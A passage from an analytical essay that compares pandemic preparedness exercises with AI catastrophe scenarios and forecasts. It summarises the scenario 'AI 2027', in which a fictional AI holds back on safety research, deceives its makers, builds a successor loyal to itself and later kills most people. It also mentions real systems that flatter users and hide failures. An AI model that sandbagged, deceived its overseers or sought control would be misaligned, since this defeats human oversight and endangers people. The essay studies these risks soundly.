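The count of eight completed lessons out of 22 is a rough guide at best. Officials marked the lesson on triage as complete because they had written internal briefing papers, although the health service was still developing the guidance that hospitals would use. An unfinished plan for influenza antivirals, meanwhile, did no harm in a coronavirus pandemic. Completing all 22 lessons would probably have helped most in care homes, but it would have left Britain's largest gap open, because none of them concerned mass testing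 or contact tracing.

Some of the completed work proved useful. Besides the draft bill that became the Coronavirus Act, officials had "sleeping" research contracts that they could activate in an emergency. They had reviewed these after Cygnus and extended three to diseases other than influenza. These included a contract for surveying how the public understood official messages, which they activated for COVID-19. The prison service drew on its Cygnus planning in the first stages of its response.

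The follow-up may also have done harm by reassuring people. Matt Hancock told the inquiry that hearing about the readiness board had persuaded him that "essentially everything was in hand". The minutes of a ministerial discussion of Cygnus in February 2017 omitted its central finding, that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic. Outsiders who might have pressed the point, such as private care home providers and the Royal College of Nursing, could not see the report. The government published it only in October 2020, after a leak to the Guardian. Hallett has since recommended a national exercise at least every three years, with published findings, and the UK Government (2025) has issued progress updates on both.

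### South Korea's test for an unknown coronavirus

South Korea has the best-documented case of an exercise changing a country's response to COVID-19. On 17 December 2019, two weeks before Wuhan disclosed its cluster of pneumonia cases, the national disease control agency held a tabletop exercise on laboratory work. In the scenario, a South Korean family returns from China with pneumonia of unknown cause, which spreads to their colleagues and to medical workers. Reuters, which saw a government document about the exercise, reported on it the following March (RNZ, 2020). An expert involved said the exercise had led directly to tools the country used less than a month later.

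The Japan Times (2020) reported that the team responded to the scenario by developing an algorithm for finding the pathogen. *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues at the agency, says that a task force formed in 2018 had already written the algorithm, which sets out the tests to run on a patient with an unexplained illness. It covered SARS, MERS and the common human coronaviruses, but not a new one. Staff learned from the exercise that they needed a pan-coronavirus test, which copies a stretch of genetic code that coronaviruses share so that scientists can read it and identify the virus.

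They added this test in early January. On 19 January a woman arriving from Wuhan was identified as a suspected case at Incheon airport. Her sample was negative for eight common respiratory viruses and positive on the pan-coronavirus test, and its sequence matched the genome that China had published a week earlier. The agency confirmed her as the country's first case the next day. All 18 regional public laboratories were running the pan-coronavirus test by 24 January, and by the end of the month they also had a test specific to the new virus. By 9 March, 118 institutions could run about 20,000 tests a day in total.

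It is less clear how much of this depended on the exercise. The method for the general test was published in 2008, and Kim and colleagues say the agency adopted it partly because of reports that a new coronavirus was causing the Wuhan cases. Thailand reported a case six days before the woman landed at Incheon. The exercise therefore probably saved days, perhaps a week or two. The later expansion of testing relied on commercial test kits, emergency authorisation and a system for checking each laboratory's accuracy, and nobody could have set up any of these in two weeks.

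Even so, the South Korean case weakens the excuse that warnings in late 2019 came too late to be useful. The laboratory staff found a small problem they could fix themselves. American officials, by contrast, were still finishing the Crimson Contagion report that December, and many of its recommendations needed money from Congress or agreement between departments.

### Vietnam's MERS exercise

Vietnam tested much more of its system. From 7 to 9 August 2018, its health ministry ran a full-scale exercise in Hanoi and Quang Ninh province, with help from WHO and the American CDC. *Testing early warning and response systems through a full-scale exercise in Vietnam* (Clara, Dao and colleagues, 2021) describes how an actor playing a 54-year-old businessman walked into a district hospital with a cough and shortness of breath. The businessman had been to the Middle East, but all four actors in the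 exercise were told to reveal such details only when staff asked for them.

The hospital reported the case to the district health centre within 15 minutes. Another actor, playing the businessman's household employee, went to a local clinic, which reported her illness after 22 minutes. A response team reached the hospital 16 minutes after hearing of the case. The organisers gave the regional laboratory samples containing genetic material from the MERS virus, and its staff tested three of them correctly in four to five hours.

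The exercise also exposed faults. The doctor did not wear a mask throughout, nobody gave one to the patient or his family, and the hospital had no suitable isolation room. The response team used a form specific to MERS before ruling out more common causes such as influenza. The national emergency centre was slow to coordinate with the levels below it.

Vietnam then contained COVID-19 very well in 2020, with 35 reported deaths. Clara and colleagues, who include staff of the ministry and the CDC, say only that the country "may have been better able" to do so because of the exercise and the improvements that followed. They are right to be cautious, because local health workers were already using one of the signals that later helped to find imported COVID-19 cases, or something very close to it, at the time of the exercise. The signal was fever and a respiratory infection in someone who had recently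 been abroad, and it was part of a surveillance system that Vietnam had piloted in 2016 and 2017. The players also knew the date of the exercise, so they were more alert than on an ordinary day.

### Practice or experience

South Korea and Vietnam may have responded well because they had learned from real epidemics rather than from exercises. MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, and Vietnam had a SARS outbreak in 2003. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* attributes South Korea's success to this kind of experience.

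I think South Korea's experience with MERS explains more of its success than its exercise does. The experience gave the country laboratories, laws and a public that understood quarantine, while the exercise improved one test. Their effects are hard to separate, though, because the agency based its exercise on the MERS outbreak. British officials had based Exercise Alice on the same outbreak but never finished the quarantine plan it called for, so an outbreak abroad evidently gave them much less reason to act.

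Experience with an earlier coronavirus epidemic did not guarantee a better response either. Canada had 44 deaths from SARS in 2003, yet it had reported more than 8,000 from COVID-19 by July 2020. New Zealand, which had not had a SARS or MERS epidemic, eliminated the virus that spring with a strict lockdown and closed borders.

### The Global Health Security Index

Researchers have also compared preparedness with deaths across many countries, mostly using the Global Health Security Index. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it with the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019, the month of Event 201. It scores nearly every country out of 100 on outbreak prevention, detection and response, health system, compliance with international norms and general vulnerability. Whether a country has exercised its plans is only one of many items, so the index is at best an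 indirect test of whether exercises helped.

The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first, the United Kingdom second and New Zealand 35th. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (2021) points out that by June 2020 the two leaders were among the worst-hit countries, while Vietnam and New Zealand had done much better than their rankings suggested. Taiwan and Hong Kong, two of the most successful places at that point, were not in the index.

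Early statistical studies also reflected poorly on the index. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness* (2020) tested it alongside scores from WHO's country evaluations. Neither measure was associated with how quickly countries found their first case, and both correlated poorly with deaths per million up to July 2020. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse in COVID-19* (2022), most published attempts to check the index against the pandemic concluded that it had failed.

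The relationship between preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths depends partly on the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52, on a scale from −1 to 1). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths (−0.55). The first wave hit well-connected western European countries hardest, which may explain the early correlation, and vaccines had arrived by July 2021.

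The comparison also depends on how well countries count deaths. Suppose a well-prepared country loses 100 people per 100,000 and records 90 per cent of the deaths, while a badly prepared one loses 200 and records 30 per cent. The official figures will be 90 and 60, and the prepared country will look worse. Age distorts the comparison in the same direction, because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations.

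*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrects for both problems and holds national income constant. The table shows how the death rate 300 days after a country's first reported case changes with each additional ten points on the index. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths.

| Measure of deaths | Ratio per ten points | Margin of error |
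|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

The fully corrected figure means about 10 per cent fewer deaths for every ten points, but the margin of error extends to a ratio of 1.00, which would mean no effect. The link was stronger at 100 days, with a ratio of 0.84 (0.75 to 0.95). This fits the idea that preparation matters most at the start.

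This is some evidence that the index's scores were meaningful, but they are still a poor guide to how any one country fared. The United States scored about 30 points more than New Zealand. At a ratio of 0.90 per ten points, its death rate should have been 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of New Zealand's, other things being equal. By the end of 2020 its reported rate was about 200 times New Zealand's. Even the average effect may not be due to preparation, because richer or better-governed countries may differ in ways that income does not capture.

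### What evaluations of exercises measure

Evaluations of the exercises rarely cover performance in a real emergency. Most of the exercises that Thornton and colleagues reviewed ended with a discussion among participants, an observer's report or a questionnaire. Between 70 and 90 per cent of participants in Cygnus agreed that the exercise had achieved its aim, as did 90 per cent of those who answered a survey about Silver Swan, a Scottish influenza exercise. In Vietnam, the average scores for training and design were at least 4.4 out of 5. WHO's PanPRET-1 package also received high ratings in the Cook Islands, Costa Rica and Mongolia, according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*.

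Participants can say whether they learned whom to call or feel more confident, but they cannot easily judge whether their organisation will perform better in three years. The people who approved of Cygnus could not know that most of its lessons would not be fully implemented. Participants' opinions can also change. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* describes a 2019 Dutch influenza exercise that dealt mainly with communication and coordination. During the pandemic, health workers who had taken part said the exercise was not comparable to COVID-19, and one said that an exercise has no "face".

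Jennifer Nuzzo complained that too many capacities existed only on paper. A better measure, then, would be to make people do the work and record how well they do it. Organisers could time a laboratory as it sets up a test for an unfamiliar virus, or count how many masks reach a hospital from a national stockpile within two days. A delivery drill would reveal problems like Hancock's difficulty in getting equipment out of British stores, which a discussion might miss.

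Calling an exercise functional or full-scale does not ensure this. Crimson Contagion used real operations centres, but the risk of faulty test kits was not among its findings. Even in Vietnam, the organisers only simulated transporting samples to the laboratory, although Clara and colleagues identify transport as a frequent cause of delay. Realism is also expensive, and those three days took 9 to 12 months to plan. A ministry with a small budget may get more from several cheap drills of single tasks, preferably without telling staff the date.

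## How AI catastrophe scenarios are made and how accurate they have been

An AI catastrophe scenario describes AI causing harm on a national or global scale, through misuse, conflict or loss of human control. These scenarios take the form of written stories, role-playing games, workshops for officials or sets of alternative futures, all of which pandemic planners would recognise. Most of the people who make them, like the organisers of Event 201, do not claim to be forecasting. But *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario, says it aims to predict accurately, so it is fair to check it against events.

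### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it livelier. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that they started from the present and asked what would happen in each successive period until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started over many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

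The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. The story's most important number is the speed of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in the methods of building AI rather than increases in computing power.

| Date in the story | System | Algorithmic progress, compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times as fast |
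| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | about 50 times |

In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because programming is just one part of research and the company still depends on people to choose good experiments. Better algorithms have historically accounted for about half of all progress in AI, so Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that overall progress becomes roughly twice as fast. By then China has gathered its researchers around one company, DeepCent, and stolen Agent-2. From then on, American leaders fear that any pause will let China take the lead.

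OpenBrain starts to lose control of its systems because of how it trains them. Training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part of it rewards honesty, but outside a few areas where researchers can check the answers, it rewards claims that merely look honest as much as honest ones. Agent-4 therefore ends up wanting to succeed at tasks and advance AI, and treats the company's rules as a nuisance. It is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended. OpenBrain has asked Agent-4 to design its successor, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself.

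Researchers catch Agent-4 when they find that copies of it with random noise added do better on some safety research, as if they had been holding back. Tools for reading the system's internal activity also show it thinking about deception when it has no reason to. In October 2027 someone leaks the researchers' memo to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind.

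In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials and persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons. China's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. By the end of 2028, robot factories are producing a million new robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace both AIs with a shared one, which secretly serves its predecessors. In mid-2030 the shared AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons that cause no illness until a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours of the spraying.

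The writers added the other ending later because they also wanted a more hopeful one. In it, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link between the copies of Agent-4, brings in outside experts and questions the copies separately until their lies contradict one another. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which speeds up research only 20 times but reasons in English that people can read. The president uses the Defense Production Act, the law that puzzled the players in Crimson Contagion, to transfer other companies' computing power to OpenBrain and protect the country's lead. Humans keep control, although the committee gains much of the power.

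Unlike Clade X and Event 201, *AI 2027* includes an ending in which people act in time. It attaches no probability to either ending and says that the slowdown is not a recommendation. Kokotajlo, one of its writers, told the New York Times in 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 per cent.

### Where the dates come from

The 2027 in the title was the writers' modal year for superhuman AI, the single year they thought most likely, and their medians were somewhat later, according to a note they added in November 2025. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 15 per cent, 2029 10 per cent and 2030 10 per cent, and spreads the rest over later years. The modal year is 2027, but the chance that the event happens by the end of 2029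 is only 45 per cent, so the median falls in 2030.

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people something specific to argue about. If a story has ten independent turning points, each with an 80 per cent chance of going as written, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The danger could still be large, because many other stories could lead to the same outcome.

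The group's forecasting models have relied heavily on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates an AI's "time horizon", the length of task the AI completes at a given success rate. An 80 per cent time horizon of three hours means the AI succeeds at four out of five tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The modellers extend the trend in time horizons until the AI can replace a company's programmers, then estimate how much faster research goes after that.

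Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs to replace programmers. If the horizon doubles every four months, raising the threshold from a month's work to a year's adds log₂(12), or about 3.6, doublings, which delays the predicted date by about 14 months. People also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up.

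Lifland and his co-authors now prefer to start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they project the growth of uplift minus 1. If programmers now work at twice their old speed, that quantity is 1. Doubling it once means they work at three times their old speed, and doubling it again means five times. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would not show that the forecasts were wrong.

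### Games, workshops and alternative futures

In a role-playing game, the organisers leave more of the plot to the players. The best-known example for AI is Intelligence Rising, which researchers connected with the University of Cambridge helped develop. Teams play governments and AI companies, choose which technologies to pursue, and make or break agreements as AI grows more powerful. In 2024 the organisers published their impressions of 43 games held over four years. They reported that races between teams were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them, and that cyber theft or a sudden crisis could change the course of a game.

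The games show how people play, which is useful because the subject depends so much on human choices. But the organisers wrote the rules that make powerful AI possible and racing tempting, so the games are weak evidence about how likely a race is. They also give no probability for any outcome.

The Canadian government's exercise was closer to a seminar. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a research institute, gathered about 30 people in Ottawa for a day. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports that the organisers built scenarios for 2030 from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers have the most advanced AI.

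They arrived at five scenarios. In "AI Stall", AI is about as capable as it was at the start of the scenario and easier to control. In "Precarious Precipice", AI is advanced but still below human level overall, and society has come to depend on it. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Several rival states or companies control it in "Hypercompetition", only one does in "Hyperpower", and nobody does in "Rogue ASI".

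The organisers chose these scenarios to draw attention to neglected risks and asked participants to set aside which was most likely. A participant who counted scenarios could easily have concluded that superintelligence by 2030 had a three-in-five chance. The report gives no odds, though it calls a stall unlikely and says that superintelligence could be as little as one or two years away. It mainly recommends that governments prepare for such systems within five years, and that no one build them until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. As with Clade X, much of the case for this advice came from the material the organisers supplied rather than from the exercise itself.

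*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses a similar method but is written for readers instead of participants. It has five scenarios, based mainly on whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates, and each has two possible endings. In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data, investment dries up, and progress has largely flattened by late 2026. One ending is a "bright winter" of cheap, useful tools. In the other, a late breakthrough reaches a company that gives its models away, hackers remove the safeguards, and a wave of automated cybercrime follows.

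The centre offers these stories for testing policies and gives no probabilities. "Plateau" correctly predicted that coding agents would become routine, but its central plot has already proved wrong, because neither progress nor spending had flattened by late 2026. That hardly counts against the set, because its designers wanted widely different futures, so most were bound to be wrong. For the same reason, they would deserve little credit if one of the ten endings came close to what happens.

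### The record of AI forecasts

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the writers of *AI 2027*, published its fullest grading in February. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the speed in the story. The largest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI repairs real software. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The story gave its leading company, OpenBrain, a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the real lead to be two months at most. In the AI Futures Project's later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*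 (2026), two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain.

They used the 65 per cent figure to correct their dates. In the story, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or roughly December 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved the range later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

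Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions fairly strictly, although self-grading invites leniency. They rejected the figure of 75 per cent that they would have got by averaging over individual predictions, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. AI's time horizon had grown at 66 per cent of the predicted pace when measured against the mistaken curve, but at 104 per cent when measured against the curve their model actually produced. However, they acknowledge that some of the passages they marked as correct described things that were already true in April 2025.

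The score has since risen. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that it got many things wrong but anticipated AI that reasons step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. Both judgements come from people with a stake in the answer. There is also a selection effect, because few people would now reread a 2021 scenario that had failed. Still, export controls and step-by-step reasoning were much harder to predict than general improvement in AI.

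Other scorecards are mixed. *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued in 2024 that human-level AI was plausible by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one, that freely available models would fade, as wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Those predictions had no probabilities attached, so the hit rate of 48 per cent could reflect either bold or poor forecasting.

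In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI specialists did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
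| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
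| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of AI researchers surveyed in 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd had expected more than most people and still gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Todd thinks forecasters erred partly because they could not tell in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, and often chose a forecast between the two possibilities. Another reason is that scores on a new test tend to grow exponentially. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, so a forecaster who adds two points a year will guess too low. The superforecasters who expected COVID-19 cases to level off in February 2020 made a related mistake.

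*AI 2027* does well compared with the other forecasts, though it underestimated revenue. Its leading company has annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd estimates Anthropic's at around $65 billion for the same month. But the results in the table are not independent. If AI improves faster than expected, test scores, time horizons and sales will probably all beat expectations together, so a dozen misses in the same direction may amount to only two or three separate pieces of evidence.

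Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey designed partly to track a worldview like that of *AI 2027*. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 per cent by the end of 2025, and it reached 81 per cent. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have a large effect on economic output or employment by now.

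### The shortened dates of 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times. It moved them later during 2025, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of all programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier. The largest change came on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

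Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which agrees with 2^0.8, or 1.74. That would put real progress five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the world's best human ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

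They reached the new date by several methods.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up per point on a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
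| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| The group's main model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Several of the methods start from evidence about a single company, so the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. With an overall speed-up of 1.3 times, the same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.2 times.

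Such a speed-up is hard to measure. In METR's controlled trial in 2025, experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, whereas Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had doubled their coding speed. Both results may be right, since the tools had improved and the settings differed, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

The group's main model had also done badly. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, it had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues have not settled on an explanation, and the date of February 2027 comes from the small minority of runs that happened to match that speed-up. A good forecaster should revise a forecast after such a surprise, and this group has moved its dates both earlier and later, but as of December 2026 the dates are likely to move again.

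Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings but thinks, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), that people have read too much into them. The estimate concerns how far AI has automated AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades mostly doubt a later step, from automated research to AI that beats experts in every field. They argue that AI will need data from fields where experiments are slow, which METR's measurements at Anthropic don't address. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. The objection about the later step is stronger. It leaves the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher largely intact but removes much of the support for the 35 to 65 per cent.

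### Fast progress and catastrophe are separate claims

The race ending of *AI 2027* requires more than fast AI progress. AI also has to speed up AI research, and that research has to produce systems that outperform people at nearly everything. Those systems must have goals their makers did not intend and be able to hide them. Companies and governments have to keep developing AI despite warnings, and the systems must then be able and inclined to kill the people in their way.

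Graders have tested the claim about speed, and most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. METR's estimate is early evidence on the claim about research. Nobody has tested the later steps as the scenario describes them. The scenario has AI flattering its users and hiding evidence of its failures, but Kokotajlo and colleagues could already cite research that had found such flattery in real systems. Occasionally lying about a failed task is also quite different from secretly designing a successor. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026, and the scenario's entire loss of control happens after that year.

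A good record of predicting AI capabilities therefore lends only limited support to a forecast of catastrophe. The best evidence comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median specialist gave it 3 per cent. When the institute scored the questions that had come due by 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and specialists 8.6 per cent, to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But the institute found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction.

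Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of methods for training AI on human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. The AI Futures Project has turned from prediction to advice, and its July report, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), recommends that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

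Another year without a takeover would be only weak evidence against such warnings. Suppose one person puts the chance of a takeover in that year at 10 per cent and another at 1 per cent. A year without one favours the second estimate by 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1, which is about as weak as the evidence from eight years without a Modi-SARS pandemic. The problem is worse in the race ending of *AI 2027*, because the AI behaves impeccably until it no longer needs people. By 2029, diseases have cures, poverty has ended, the researchers who warned of disaster are ridiculed, and to almost everyone the world looks just as it would if the AI were safe.

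## Whether the pandemic record carries over to AI

The most widely read comparison of AI with COVID-19 is more about jobs than catastrophe. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026), who runs an AI start-up, asked readers to think back to February 2020, when only a few people were talking about a virus spreading overseas. He wrote that AI had reached the same "this seems overblown" phase. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, wrote that the essay had been read over 70 million times, and objected that COVID-19 was "indifferent to human institutions", whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation and slow-moving organisations. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, complained that opening with a pandemic would frighten people and make them overlook how AI could help them.

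The weakness of Shumer's comparison is that false alarms also seem overblown at first. Someone who stocked up on food for the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which turned out to be mild, would have looked much like someone who did so in February 2020. The speed at which cases were growing set 2020 apart, so alarm about AI has to be justified by measurements of AI.

Other writers have drawn more careful inferences from the pandemic. Some expect institutions to see the danger from AI and still fail to act. Others think catastrophe scenarios exaggerate. A third group thinks scenario writers misjudge people more than they misjudge the hazard.

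### Seeing the danger and failing to act

Krakovna (2020) made the first of these arguments in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, written during the pandemic's first months. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to having overwhelming ones. Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only relative to a faster takeoff, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

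A slow AI takeoff could be safer than a fast one because people would have the chance to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a serious problem. Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argues that the pandemic offered the same opportunities and that most institutions wasted them. Governments had experience of SARS, but its lessons did not apply well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most of them neither stocked up on protective equipment nor built up testing. Their failure to take cheap precautions against a familiar danger is a bad sign for how they would handle AI, whose dangers are harder to picture.

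Agreement about the threat also came late. In March 2020, people were still calling the virus "just like the flu", and they sounded prudent while those who wanted early action seemed to be panicking. Krakovna expects the same with AI, because people can keep dismissing each advance as not real AI.

A later addition to the post gives examples from the rest of the pandemic. Britain delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant partly because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas". Canada and Britain imposed travel bans against Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, so institutions may improve with practice, at least when a new danger resembles the last one.

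One published reply to Krakovna accepts that governments handled COVID-19 badly but gives three reasons to expect a better response to AI. The weakest reason is that the pandemic brought unfamiliar problems, such as a worldwide shortage of masks, whereas the causes of misalignment will probably be much the same in weak systems as in powerful ones. HHS had foreseen the mask shortage in 2019, so unfamiliarity does not explain that failure.

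Another reason is that a slow AI takeoff would give governments more time than the pandemic did. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. If cases double every four days, they double 15 times in two months and grow more than 30,000-fold. If the length of task an AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by only about 40 per cent in two months. Governments as slow as those of 2020 could therefore keep up with a slow takeoff if something prompted them to start. In 2020 they acted because hospitals were filling, and AI may never produce an emergency that makes the remedy so clear. Governments would also have less time if AI speeds up its own development as much as the AI Futures Project now expects.

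The remaining reason is that developers can decide not to build a dangerous AI, whereas nobody decides whether a new virus appears. This difference helps only if every capable developer makes the same decision. It also makes governments' actions before 2020, when the danger was still hypothetical, the relevant part of the pandemic record. That part is not encouraging. For example, work arising from Exercise Cygnus was left unfinished.

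Krakovna's argument leaves out that the response grew stronger, which is what surprised many forecasters most. Martin (2020), in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future), collected predictions from the first months of the pandemic, when many people correctly expected poor planning but wrongly expected the response to stay weak. On 1 March one contributor to the internet forum LessWrong predicted that half the world would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million people would die. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that governments could succeed by copying a few surface features of China's policy, but Germany and New Zealand controlled their first waves in roughly that way. Behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that the public would not comply with a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher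 than expected.

Martin concludes that people and governments have a strong short-term aversion to danger, which requires no foresight. People stay at home when cases rise and go out again when cases fall, which can keep each infected person infecting about one other. Planning adds to this effect. Lockdowns cut the number to between 0.6 and 0.8 in Europe and to 0.4 in Wuhan. Atkeson and Kissler later found that Americans changed their behaviour in similar ways under different state policies, which supports Martin's conclusion.

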